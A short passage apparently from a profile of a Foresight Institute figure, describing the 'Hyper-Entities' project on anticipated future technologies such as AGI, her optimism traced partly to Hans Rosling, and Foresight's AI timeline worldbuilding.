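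Erkers and Petrini worked together again on *Hyper-Entities*, for which they picked 39 future systems from more than 300 candidates in Foresight podcasts, course submissions and essays. A "hyper-entity" is something that doesn't exist yet but already affects what people invest in and how they coordinate. AGI seems to fit this definition well. The idea gives a reason to work on scenarios, since it implies that a future can affect the present if enough people expect it.

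Her hopefulness seems to be partly temperament. According to the summary of her 2026 interview with Bill Burke, she said she had an optimistic bias, which came partly from frustration with pessimism and partly from Hans Rosling, the Swedish physician who used statistics to show that the world was doing better than people thought. On climate change, she recommended looking at the data and concentrating on the most effective measures rather than on small personal sacrifices that feel pointless. Her definition of hope as "optimism with a plan" fits AI Pathways fairly well, since it includes timelines and lists of obstacles. She also talked about Foresight's worldbuilding projects for 2035 and 2045, whose AI timelines now show faster progress than they did at first.
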